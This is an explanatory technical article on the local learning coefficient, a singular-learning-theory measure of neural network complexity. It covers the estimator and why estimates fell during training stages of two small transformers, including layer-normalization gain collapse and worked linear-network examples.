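# Training stages in which a neural network's estimated complexity falls

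## How the complexity of a partly trained network is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a neural network is at a given point in training. Roughly, it describes how precisely the network's internal numbers must be set for it to perform as well as it does. Estimates of the LLC usually rise as a network learns, but in some small transformers, the type of network on which language models run, they also fall for long stretches while performance keeps improving. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues found such stretches in two models, one trained on text and the other on artificial regression problems (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024). It is still unclear what a fall means. The network may have come to compute a simpler function, or the same function in a less constrained way. It may also have lost leftover parts, or the measurement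 may be wrong.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Watanabe's original coefficient describes a whole class of models. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to a single trained network and found a way to estimate it for modern-sized networks.

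### Weights, loss and the parts of a transformer

A network's weights are a list of d numbers, w, that determine which function the network computes. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network's predictions fit the data. For a language model, it is the average negative log probability of the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Each training step draws a small batch of examples, finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. Training repeats this many thousands of times. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of these steps. A curve of complexity over training is made up of separate measurements, one per checkpoint.

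The theory concerns the population loss, which is the average loss over the data distribution. In practice, researchers have only n examples, and the average loss over those is the empirical loss, Lₙ(w).

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then takes its input from these vectors and adds its output back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at each token position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into scores for the possible next tokens or, in a regression model, into a predicted number.

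Layers come in two types. An MLP layer is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. An attention layer has several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. Phuong and Hutter (2022) describe the computation in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*. Each head computes a query q from the vector at the current position, and a key kₜ and a value vₜ from the vector at each position t in the context. The score for position t is the inner product of q and kₜ, divided by the square root of their dimension. A softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head's output is the sum of the values weighted by these shares. In a language model, a mask sets the share of every later position to zero.

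One more part matters a good deal for falling LLC estimates. In the transformers that Hoogland and colleagues trained, a layer normalization precedes each attention or MLP layer and also the unembedding. It rescales the incoming vector x to a standard size. For coordinate i the operation, following *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), is

gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. The factor gᵢ is the gain, and training adjusts it along with the bias bᵢ and all the other weights. In *Layer Normalization* (2016) the gains start at 1 and the biases at 0 by default. A gain of zero cuts its coordinate off from whatever comes next.

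### Degeneracy and the volume of low-loss weights

The number of weights, d, is a poor measure of a neural network's complexity. Engineers can often delete a large share of a trained network's weights, or train a much smaller network to imitate it. Lau and colleagues take this as a sign that the information in a network is partly independent of its size.

The underlying reason is degeneracy, the freedom to change the weights near a given setting without changing the loss. For example, if a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doesn't change the function. The function depends only on the product w₁w₂, so the two weights act as one parameter. Statisticians call a model regular if each function has only one setting of the parameters and a small change to the parameters always detectably changes the predictions. All other models, including neural networks,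 are singular.

The LLC measures degeneracy through volume. Let u be a setting of the weights at a local minimum of the population loss, and draw a ball around u small enough that no point in it has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of all the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds that of u by less than ε. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and Watanabe's theory gives the form of the shrinking:

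V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, which is always a positive rational number, the multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and c is a constant. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. Halving the tolerance then divides the volume by 2^λ, so the volume shrinks faster when λ is higher. Specifying the weights closely enough to halve an already small error therefore takes λ more bits.

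Some losses are simple enough to work out by hand. Hoogland and colleagues use the first three below, which have three weights each, as examples. The others have two weights each.

| Loss near its minimum at zero | How the low-loss volume shrinks | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁w₁² + a₂w₂² + a₃w₃² | ε^(3/2) | 3/2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂², with w₃ unused | ε | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | ε | 1 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
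| w₁²w₂⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |

In the first row, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid with half-axes √(ε/a₁), √(ε/a₂) and √(ε/a₃), so its volume is (4π/3) · ε^(3/2) / √(a₁a₂a₃). The coefficients affect only the constant in front, not the exponent of 3/2. In the second row, the region is a cylinder with a cross-section of area πε and a length along w₃ that does not depend on ε, so the exponent is 1. In the third row, all three weights affect the loss, but it is so flat in w₂ and w₃ that the region's extent in those directions shrinks only like ε^(1/4). Multiplying the three extents gives ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/4) · ε^(1/4) = ε, so λ is again 1.

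One can therefore read the LLC as half an effective parameter count. Each weight on which the loss depends quadratically contributes 1/2, so a network with d weights and no degeneracy has λ = d/2. An unused weight contributes nothing, and a weight with a quartic effect contributes 1/4, as if it were half a parameter. These contributions add up only when the loss is a sum of separate terms. If the loss is the product w₁²w₂⁴, it stays low when either weight is near zero, and λ is the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4. In the second and third rows, one unused weight and two quartic weights both lower λ from 3/2 to 1, so one cannot distinguish the two cases from λ alone.

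Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing a low LLC as a wide valley in the loss, because width ordinarily means curvature, which the coefficients a₁, a₂ and a₃ describe. Dividing all three by a thousand makes the valley much wider but leaves λ at 3/2. Curvature is usually measured with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which misses much of what the LLC measures. For example, every entry in the Hessians of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ is zero when both weights are zero, but the first loss has twice the LLC of the second there. Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not alter the LLC, so describing the same model in different units cannot make it look simpler.

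### From volume to an estimate

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights, and exact formulas exist for only a few families of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks among these families, and its own method covers only models with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for three-layer networks with a broad class of activation functions. Researchers have to use sampling to estimate the complexity of a transformer.

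The idea is to disturb the weights of a checkpoint at random and see how much the loss goes up. If there are many ways to move without harm, it goes up little. With u now standing for the checkpoint's weights, the estimator of Lau and colleagues is

λ̂(u) = nβ · ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(u) )

where E[Lₙ(w)] is the average loss of weights w drawn from a probability distribution proportional to

exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·|w − u|² )

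The first term in the exponent makes low-loss weights more probable. Raising the inverse temperature β strengthens this effect, so that nearly all the samples lie close to the valley floor instead of spreading up its sides. Since β only appears multiplied by n, nβ acts as an effective number of examples. The second term acts like a spring that pulls the samples toward the checkpoint and keeps them from drifting to another region of weights. The localization strength γ sets how strong this pull is.

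The case of a single weight shows why a rise in loss, multiplied by nβ, gives the exponent of a volume. If the loss is a·w^k, with k even, and we leave out the spring, the distribution is proportional to exp(−nβ·a·w^k). Integrating shows that the average of nβ·a·w^k is exactly 1/k, whatever the coefficient a. A quadratic weight therefore gives 1/2 and a quartic weight 1/4, the same contributions as before. More generally, when the low-loss volume grows like ε^λ, the average excess loss is about λ/(nβ) for large nβ. Lau and colleagues derive the estimator differently, from the free energy, a score from Bayesian learning that trades loss against complexity.

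With the spring term, the curvature no longer cancels exactly. For a quadratic weight with γ above zero, the result is 1/2 multiplied by 2nβa/(2nβa + γ), which is less than 1/2 and depends on a. A practical estimate is therefore somewhat sensitive to curvature, unlike the exact LLC, and this is one of several ways it can be misleading.

The theory suggests an inverse temperature of β = 1/log n, where n is the number of training examples. When n is large, this setting requires very small sampling steps, and therefore larger batches and longer runs. Hoogland and colleagues found it easier to sample at a higher temperature, so they replaced nβ = n/log n with nβ = m/log m, where m is the number of examples in a batch. For their language model m was 100, which makes nβ about 21.7.

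### One sampling run

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with added noise and a pull back toward the starting weights. Each run is called a chain.

1. Set w equal to the checkpoint's weights u.
2. Draw a random batch of m examples, compute the loss Lₘ(w) on it, and write the value down.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss, ∇Lₘ(w).
4. Add to w the step (η/2) · [ −nβ·∇Lₘ(w) + γ·(u − w) ] plus random Gaussian noise with variance η in every coordinate, where η is the step size.
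5. Go back to step 2, and repeat a few hundred or a few thousand times.
6. Average the recorded losses, if necessary leaving out an early portion in which the chain was still spreading out from u. Subtract the loss at u and multiply by nβ.

In step 4, the gradient moves the weights toward lower loss and the spring pulls them back toward the checkpoint, while the noise keeps them from settling at either. After enough steps, how often the weights visit each part of the region around u roughly follows the distribution above. Using the batch losses from step 2 instead of the loss on the full dataset is a shortcut that avoids extra computation, since the sampler has to compute the batch losses anyway.

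For each checkpoint of the two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps, with η = 0.001 and γ = 100. For the regression model, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. They reset the random seed at every checkpoint, so all the chains in a curve used the same batches and the same noise. This smooths the curve, which had the same overall shape when they varied the seeds. Training the language model took about 6 GPU hours, and estimating its LLC across the checkpoints took about 200.

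The chain's settings have to be chosen carefully. If the steps are too small, the chain never spreads out and the estimate comes out too low. If they are too large, the chain diverges. If the spring is too weak, the chain can escape to a place with lower loss than the checkpoint, which may make the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues recommend counting the recorded losses only once they have stopped rising.

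At nβ = 21.7, an LLC estimate of 50 would mean that the sampled weights have, on average, a loss 2.3 higher than the checkpoint's. That is a large rise for a language model, whereas the LLC is defined in the limit where the allowed rise in loss goes to zero.

The best evidence for the accuracy of these estimates comes from deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps between them. Theory gives the exact learning coefficients of these networks, and Lau and colleagues found that their estimates agreed closely with the exact values for networks of up to 100 million weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports a test of five samplers against known volume scaling, on models of up to roughly the same size. The best was a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight based on the size of that weight's recent gradients. These results are encouraging, but deep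 linear networks have no attention heads or layer normalization, and there is no proof that an SGLD chain converges to the right distribution.

For transformers, there is no exact value to compare the estimates with. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore do not claim that the absolute numbers are accurate, but they see reason to trust the order, so a higher estimate probably means a higher true coefficient. Comparing estimates can be informative. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated LLC fell and accuracy on new images rose. The training loss could not be used to distinguish most of these runs because it had reached zero.

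The definition of the LLC also assumes that the network is at a local minimum, which is very unlikely in the middle of training. The estimator's formula still gives a number at any setting of the weights, and Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable numbers throughout training when the spring was strong enough. This stability is some reassurance, but it does not make the numbers LLCs in the strict sense.

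### What "complexity" means here

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the LLC as a measure of "effective local complexity". The LLC applies to one setting of the weights in one architecture. Unlike the length of the shortest program that computes the learned function, it does not measure the complexity of the function itself.

Partly in answer to a critique of singular learning theory by Joar Skalse, Lau and colleagues built an example in which the more complex function has the lower LLC. A model has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is a very simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ only when w is 1, and near that point the squared error grows quadratically, so λ is 1/2. It computes f₂ only when w is 0, where the squared error grows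 like w¹⁶, so λ is only 1/16. The LLC therefore ranks the lookup table as simpler *for this model*. Lau and colleagues concede that the example is contrived. The weights of a real network seem to act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two finished programs, and they think a low LLC may go with a simple function in such networks. This is a conjecture, and a fall in the LLC cannot by itself establish that the function became simpler.

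The LLC also depends on the data, because the loss is an average over inputs. The same weights can therefore have different LLCs on different datasets. For example, in a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, if x₁ and x₂ vary independently, both weights affect the loss and λ is 1. If x₂ is zero in all the data, w₂ can take any value without changing the loss, and λ is 1/2.

Wang and colleagues used this dependence to define the refined LLC. One can hold every weight fixed except those of a single component, such as one attention head, and measure the volume only in the remaining directions. One can also replace the training data with another distribution, or do both. The estimator is nearly the same, except that the SGLD steps change only the chosen weights and the batches come from the chosen data. In a two-layer language model, they compared two induction heads, which help the model continue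 a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. At the end of training, the two heads had nearly identical refined LLCs on the training text, but one had a clearly higher refined LLC on computer code.

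## The stages in which the estimate was seen to fall

In-context learning is the ability to get better at a task by using the current input, with no change to the weights. Hoogland and colleagues chose their two training set-ups because small transformers learn to do this in both. The LLC estimate rose for most of the language model's training. In the regression model, it rose steeply and then fell for more than half of the run.

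### Two small transformers

The language model has two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLP layers, and 3,355,016 weights, about three quarters of which belong to the token embedding and the unembedding. Its vocabulary of 5,000 tokens is a tenth the size of GPT-2's, and it can process 1,024 tokens at a time. It was trained for 50,000 steps of 100 sequences each, or about 5 billion tokens, in a single pass over a filtered part of the Pile, a large public text collection. The optimizer was AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights toward zero.

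The regression model is much smaller, with 51,717 weights in two layers, each of which combines four attention heads with an MLP. Every training sequence poses a new problem. A random draw fixes four hidden coefficients, the task vector τ, and the sequence then lists eight pairs of an input x and an answer y. Each x is a random vector of four numbers, and

y = τ · x + noise

The coefficients and the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, and the noise has a variance of 0.125. The model predicts each y from its x and all the earlier pairs. The loss is the squared error, averaged over the eight positions. Four pairs would be enough to solve for τ exactly if there were no noise, but with noise, further pairs still help. Every sequence has a new τ, so memorizing answers is useless and the model has to infer the coefficients from the context. A model that doesn't use the earlier pairs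 can do no better than predict zero, which gives an average squared error of 4 + 0.125 = 4.125.

The regression run lasted 500,000 steps of 256 fresh sequences each. The optimizer, Adam, applied no weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain the fall in this run's LLC estimate. The learning rate schedule may have contributed. The rate was constant for the language model, but in the regression run it rose for the first half of training and declined over the second. Lau and colleagues had found lower LLC estimates in image classifiers trained with higher learning rates, and most of the fall in the regression model's estimate happened while the rate was still rising. But the schedule cannot fully explain the fall, because the estimate had risen steeply earlier, when the rate was also rising.

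### How flat points divide training into stages

A stage is a stretch of training between two flat points of the LLC curve. The raw estimates are noisy, so Hoogland and colleagues first used a Gaussian process to fit a smooth curve to them. They then computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They used the logarithm because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. Stage boundaries are the checkpoints where this slope is zero.

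Peaks and troughs are easy to find in this way, because the slope changes sign there. But the curve can also flatten partway through a climb or descent without becoming level. For these cases the researchers set a tolerance, and they count a checkpoint as a boundary if the slope there is within the tolerance of zero and closer to zero than at the checkpoints around it. Which boundaries they find depends on this tolerance, the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and the choice of a logarithmic time axis. Once someone has fixed these, a program can find the boundaries without further judgment.

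The regression model's estimate falls in two consecutive stages, and the boundary between them is a slow patch in a single long descent. A different tolerance could merge the two stages or split them further, and Hoogland and colleagues found several more candidate boundaries in this model when they relaxed the tolerance. The descent begins at a peak and ends at a trough, neither of which depends on the tolerance.

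### How much the loss and the estimate changed

The procedure gave five stages for each model. Hoogland and colleagues label these stages LM1 to LM5 and LR1 to LR5. The loss in both tables is the test loss, measured on data kept out of training.

| Language model stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
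| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | **−1.57** | Some heads start attending to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | In-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No clear change found |

| Regression model stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
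| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicting zero whatever the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | **−12.3** | Worse predictions for very large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | **−44.1** | Further changes in the weights |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No clear change found |

The loss went down in all ten stages, including the three in which the LLC estimate fell. Worsening performance therefore does not explain the falls in either model.

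The falls differ greatly in size. The regression model's estimate fell by a total of 56.4 over 280,000 of the 500,000 training steps, losing a third of the 170.4 it had gained before. The language model's estimate fell by 1.57 over 2,000 of 50,000 steps. That is about 3 percent of its earlier gain and less than 1 percent of its value at the time, small enough that it could be estimation noise. For comparison, when the researchers repeated the regression model's estimates with different random seeds, the standard deviation averaged 4.2 over training.

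The two models also learned at different rates while the estimate fell. The regression model's loss fell by about 0.057 per thousand steps in LR2 but by less than 0.001 in LR3, which is consistent with a model that has learned nearly everything it can and is becoming simpler. The language model's loss fell by 0.09 per thousand steps in LM3, about twice as fast as in LM4, the stage in which it acquired in-context learning. If something in the language model became simpler in LM3, it did so while the model was still learning.

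A second line of evidence for the stages comes from the models' outputs alone. In the first version of *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, the team recorded each model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs throughout training. They reduced each record to its three main directions of variation, traced the model's path through this three-dimensional space, and looked for moments when the path turned in every two-dimensional view at once. The language model's path made one such turn at step 7,000, shortly after the model's LLC estimate peaked at step 6,500. The regression model's path made one at step 34,500, somewhat before that model's estimate peaked at step 40,000.

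This suggests that the outputs began to change in a different way at around the time the estimate began to fall. The evidence is weak, because the timing matches only roughly. The team also warns in *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a 2024 companion post to the paper, that a random walk produces similar curves. They guarded against this by requiring the turn to appear in every view.

### What the models could do before and during the falls

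Hoogland and colleagues tracked the language model's abilities by comparing its predictions with simple statistics of the training text. The simplest are bigram frequencies, which give the probability of each next token given only the current one. By the end of LM1, the model's average score against these frequencies was within 0.3 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of the loss) of the best possible. The model then moved on to longer sequences, which requires information about the order of the tokens. To check this, the researchers set the position embedding, the part of the input that encodes each token's position, to zero. This made almost no difference to the loss up to step 900, but clearly raised it afterwards.

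To measure in-context learning, they subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the text in between. Most of this gain came in LM4. The improvement also appears in single words such as "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into three pieces. Over LM3 and LM4, the model got better at predicting the later pieces when the name had already appeared in the passage. No measure of behavior that they report is distinctive to LM3, the falling stage, but they did notice a change inside the attention heads during that stage.

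At the end of LR1, the regression model was predicting close to zero for everything, which is the best policy for a model that ignores the context. In LR2 it began to use the earlier pairs. The researchers tracked two gains separately. The gain between the first and fourth positions measures how well the model locates τ from a handful of examples, and the gain between the fourth and eighth measures how well it refines its guess with further noisy examples. Refinement stopped improving at around step 23,000, but the model kept getting better at locating τ for the entire run, including while its LLC estimate fell.

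These results all concern inputs like those the model saw in training. Hoogland and colleagues also tested the model on inputs drawn from a normal distribution with variance g, where g is 1 in training. For g = 10, a typical input has a squared length of 40. Under the training distribution, an input at least that long is expected about once in 23 million draws, or a few dozen times among the roughly one billion inputs of the whole run. How the model handles such inputs therefore has almost no effect on its training loss.

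The error on these inputs did not change steadily:

- Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, while the model was starting to use the context, its outputs shrank rapidly toward zero for inputs much larger or much smaller than usual.
- From 4,000 to 23,000 it recovered on moderately unusual inputs, with g up to about 30.
- From 23,000 to about 80,000 its predictions for the most extreme inputs moved even closer to zero.
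- Between about 75,000 and 130,000 it moved away from predicting zero for the extreme inputs, and the error grew for all inputs with g above roughly 3.
- From step 320,000 the error was roughly constant.

The model therefore became better at the regression problems it was likely to meet and worse at those with unusually large inputs. In the first version of the paper, the team called this "overfitting" to the input distribution, in quotation marks. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its particular training examples and does worse on new ones from the same source. Here every batch was new and the test loss kept falling.

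The problem was specific to large x, not to large numbers in general. When the researchers ran the same test with unusually large coefficients τ, which also produce large answers y, the error on those tasks fell steadily after step 23,000.

The timing makes it harder to connect the loss of accuracy on large inputs to the falling LLC estimate. Accuracy deteriorated from about step 75,000 to 130,000, almost entirely within LR3, and the estimate fell by 12.3 in that stage. It fell much more, by 44.1, in LR4, after most of the deterioration had happened. If the loss of accuracy on large inputs were the main cause of the lower estimate, one would expect the larger fall in LR3. During both stages many layer normalization gains collapsed toward zero, and Hoogland and colleagues think this may account for part of the fall.

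### A one-layer model and five repeats

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a language model with a single attention layer and 3,091,336 weights on the same kind of text. Its LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900. At step 900, both this model and the two-layer model came closest to the bigram frequencies, began to benefit from the position embedding, and started to improve quickly on common longer sequences. The two-layer model's LLC estimate rose over those 500 steps, even though the two models were learning much the same things.

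The researchers did not look closely into the cause, but they point out that in both this model and LM3 the fall came before a noticeable bump in the loss curve. The fall in the one-layer model cannot be due to heads in a second layer starting to use information supplied by the first, because the model has no second layer. This is a reason for caution in explaining the fall in LM3, which has two layers, that way, although the two falls may have different causes.

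The researchers trained each of the two main models five times, with different starting weights and batch orders. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, including the short fall in LM3. In three of them the procedure divided LM5 into two more stages, but the estimates are noisy late in training and the team draws no conclusions from this. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5, with very little variation between them.

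The fall was only 1.57, but it appeared at the same point in five separate runs, which is the best reason to think it was not due to chance. This does not show that the networks became less complex, because an estimator that is biased at a certain point in training would be biased there in every run.

### Four ways to read a fall

In the first version, the team called it natural to interpret a falling stage as the simplification or compression of an existing algorithm, but did not consider the evidence conclusive. Their companion post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, goes a little further. Using the regression model as its example, it loosely describes such a stage as one in which the model discards information while moving toward simpler algorithms that perform equally well. The team writes there that the fall in LM3 "remains mysterious".

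One revision of the paper was called *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Hoogland and colleagues showed similar caution about cause and effect when they replaced "Drives" with "and" for publication in 2025. The new title fits their evidence, which shows that the LLC estimate and the networks' structure change together. They say that establishing a causal link is beyond the scope of the paper.

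A fall in the estimate could mean at least four things, and more than one may apply to the same stage.

The network may have come to compute a simpler function. The regression model's worse predictions for large inputs seem to support this, since a rule that only has to hold for common inputs can be simpler than one that holds for all inputs. But the correct rule in this task is already fairly simple, and a model could also fail on large inputs because it has replaced something close to that rule with an intricate approximation that works only over a limited range. To support the claim that the function became simpler, researchers would have to describe it before and after the estimate fell and show that the later function is simpler.

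Alternatively, the function may have stayed the same while the weights moved to a place where the loss constrains them less. For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁w₂²x and the right answer is always zero, so the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂⁴. With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the model predicts zero for every x. Near this point the loss grows like w₁², so the LLC is 1/2. If training now moves w₂ from 1 to 0, the model still predicts zero for every x, but the LLC drops to 1/4. Something similar could have happened in the regression model when its gains collapsed. It can't be the full explanation, because the loss kept falling and the predictions for large inputs changed, so the function must have changed too. But the changes in the function could still be minor compared with the changes in how the weights represent it.

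A third possibility is that training removed parts the network no longer needed. Early in training, a network may build a crude mechanism that a better one later makes unnecessary. As long as the old mechanism still affects the output, the network's performance depends on the weights of both. Once the old mechanism is gone, fewer weights matter and the LLC should be lower. If this happened, examining the network should reveal a component that contributed to the predictions before the fall but not after it, and another component performing the same function afterwards.

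Finally, the estimate may have fallen although the complexity did not. One possible cause is curvature, because the estimate is somewhat sensitive to it. Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC estimate with the curvature for the regression model, measuring curvature by the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. From about step 20,000, the curvature was decreasing while the estimate was still rising. Both then fell until the curvature began to increase at about step 120,000. The estimate continued to fall until step 320,000.

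The long fall therefore does not just reflect changes in curvature along the steepest directions. However, these Hessian measures provide little information about the many directions in which the loss is nearly flat, where the sampler's pull toward the checkpoint distorts the estimate most.

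## How collapsing weights can lower the learning coefficient

Collapsing layer normalization gains may explain part of the fall. Once some weights reach zero, other weights stop affecting the output, so the loss constrains fewer of them. Hoogland and colleagues also apply this argument to similar changes in the unembedding, both embeddings and several attention heads. In small linear networks, where the LLC can be calculated exactly, the argument holds only in some cases.

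No training rule pushed these weights toward zero. The run used neither weight decay nor dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Hoogland and colleagues therefore describe the collapse as implicit regularization, meaning that something in the optimizer or the model itself favored it.

### What shrank, and when

The regression model's residual stream has 64 coordinates at each position. The final layer normalization multiplies each of them by its own gain, and the unembedding then adds them up. Leaving out the biases, the prediction is

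ŷ = Σ vᵢ · gᵢ · (zᵢ − μ) / σ

where z is the stream's final vector, gᵢ is the gain of coordinate i, and vᵢ is the unembedding weight that connects this coordinate to the answer. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the gains, the unembedding weights and the products vᵢgᵢ over training. The products matter most, because a growing vᵢ could make up for a shrinking gᵢ. All three began to collapse toward the end of LR2, and a large share of them reached zero during LR3 and LR4. By then the model was reading its prediction from a handful of coordinates. The layer's biases behaved differently. They spread out widely for a time and then returned to small values.

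The model has four more layer normalizations, one before each attention layer and each MLP. The team also plotted the share of their gains with an absolute value below 0.1. These normalizations started to change about halfway through LR2, but the collapse spread to them mainly in LR4. It was strongest just before the first attention layer, where many gains came very close to zero. Before the first MLP and the second attention layer, the gains became small but stayed clearly above zero. The normalization before the second MLP did not collapse.

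The embedding partly collapsed along one dimension. Each token is a list of five numbers, with one slot for an answer y and four for an input x, and a matrix maps this list into the 64-dimensional stream. The matrix's five singular values measure how strongly it passes on five independent directions. One of them shrank in the second half of LR2. The corresponding component explained 2.9 percent of the variance in the stream just after the embedding, compared with about 24 percent for each of the others, and its share fell by about half again by the end of training. Inputs and answers thus came to share nearly the same four dimensions, though the model can presumably still tell them apart by position, since they alternate. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so when the component explained 2.9 percent, its singular value was still about a third as large as the others.

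The positional embedding, which adds a learned vector for each of the 16 positions, also lost singular values, starting in the second half of LR2 and continuing into LR3. Meanwhile, the directions it used aligned more closely with those of the token embedding.

The researchers measured the normalized entropy and variability of the attention heads, separately for x tokens and y tokens. Normalized entropy is near zero when a head puts all its attention on one position and reaches one when it spreads its attention evenly. Variability is how much a head's attention pattern changes from one input sequence to another. Near the end of LR2, several heads' attention patterns at the y tokens became concentrated and nearly the same for every sequence. For example, one head attended to the previous token, and others attended to earlier inputs or earlier answers. At the x tokens, attention stayed much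 more spread out throughout the run.

The spread of the layer-norm collapse matches the timing of the fall in the LLC estimate better than the embedding and attention-head collapses do. It happened mainly in LR4, when most of the fall occurred. The embedding and the attention heads began to collapse while the estimate was still rising. Hoogland and colleagues note that the rise slowed when the embedding collapse set in, so that collapse may have held the estimate down, but something else must have started the fall.

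### The effective-dimension argument

Suppose one linear map feeds another that has D outputs. The rank of the first map, r, is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. If the rank drops to r′, the second map no longer receives anything along r − r′ of those directions. It has D weights for each direction, and these can now take any value. A weight with a quadratic effect on the loss contributes 1/2 to the LLC, so Hoogland and colleagues count a decrease of

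D(r − r′)/2

A zero gain in layer normalization similarly stops one coordinate from varying with the input, so the next layer's weights on that coordinate act only on the bias bᵢ. This leaves those weights partly free, and they become entirely free only if the bias is also zero. In the regression model, each coordinate has 192 such weights in an attention layer (64 each for the queries, keys and values) and 64 in an MLP.

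The team also considers an attention head that always attends to one fixed earlier token and never to certain others. What the head would have read from the ignored tokens doesn't affect its output, and the team argues that this also lowers the effective dimension. They say the argument covers heads that attend only to earlier inputs or only to earlier answers, but not a head that always attends to the previous token, because every token is the previous token for some position.

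This version of the argument is weaker than the others because a head uses the same value matrix to compute the activation it reads from each token. Ignoring the answer tokens therefore frees weights in that matrix only if those tokens use directions that the input tokens don't, and the embedding collapse had been removing this difference.

### One channel, two channels and two matrices

The examples below are linear networks whose inputs are independent and have variance 1. The loss minus its minimum is then the sum of squared differences between the coefficients the network computes and the correct ones.

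Take a single channel that combines k inputs with weights u₁ to u_k and multiplies the result by a gain g. If the correct coefficients are c, the network must satisfy

g·u = c

If c is nonzero, the gain g must also be nonzero, and each of the k equations constrains the weights independently, so the LLC is k/2. If c and g are both zero, the channel is dead. The weights u can then take any value, and the only constraint is that g stays at zero, so the LLC is 1/2. For k = 64, the LLC is 32 for a live channel and 0.5 for a dead one.

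That is a large drop, close to the 32 that the effective-dimension count gives. But the function has changed, because a dead channel no longer passes on its signal. The loss would therefore go up unless that signal was no longer needed to fit the data.

The LLC can fall by the same amount without any change in the function if the channel was already computing zero. With g = 1 and u = 0, the output is zero and all 64 weights have to stay where they are, so the LLC is 32. With g = 0, the output is still zero but the LLC is 0.5. If both g and u are zero, the excess loss is the product g²·|u|², so only the smaller of the two contributions, 1/2 and k/2, counts. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) states this rule for crossing dead directions in general. The numbers are the same if the k weights come after the gain instead of before it, as when a gain feeds an attention layer.

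Now add a second channel that can supply the same signal:

g₁·u₁ + g₂·u₂ = c

If c is not zero and the second channel is live, adjusting u₂ can undo the effect of any small change to the first channel. The 130 weights must satisfy 64 equations, which leaves 66 directions in which they can move without affecting the loss. This count is the same whether or not the first channel is dead, so the LLC stays at 32 even if that channel's gain falls to zero and the second channel takes over its share. The weights u₁ are free after the collapse, but they were already free in effect because u₂ could compensate for them.

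The last example has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. A matrix A maps inputs to hidden units and a matrix B maps hidden units to outputs, so the network computes BAx. The correct output is always zero. If A is invertible, BA can be zero only if all four entries of B are zero, which gives an LLC of 2. If both matrices are zero, the rank of A has dropped from 2 to 0, and by the count the LLC should fall by 2, to zero, but its true value is 3/2.

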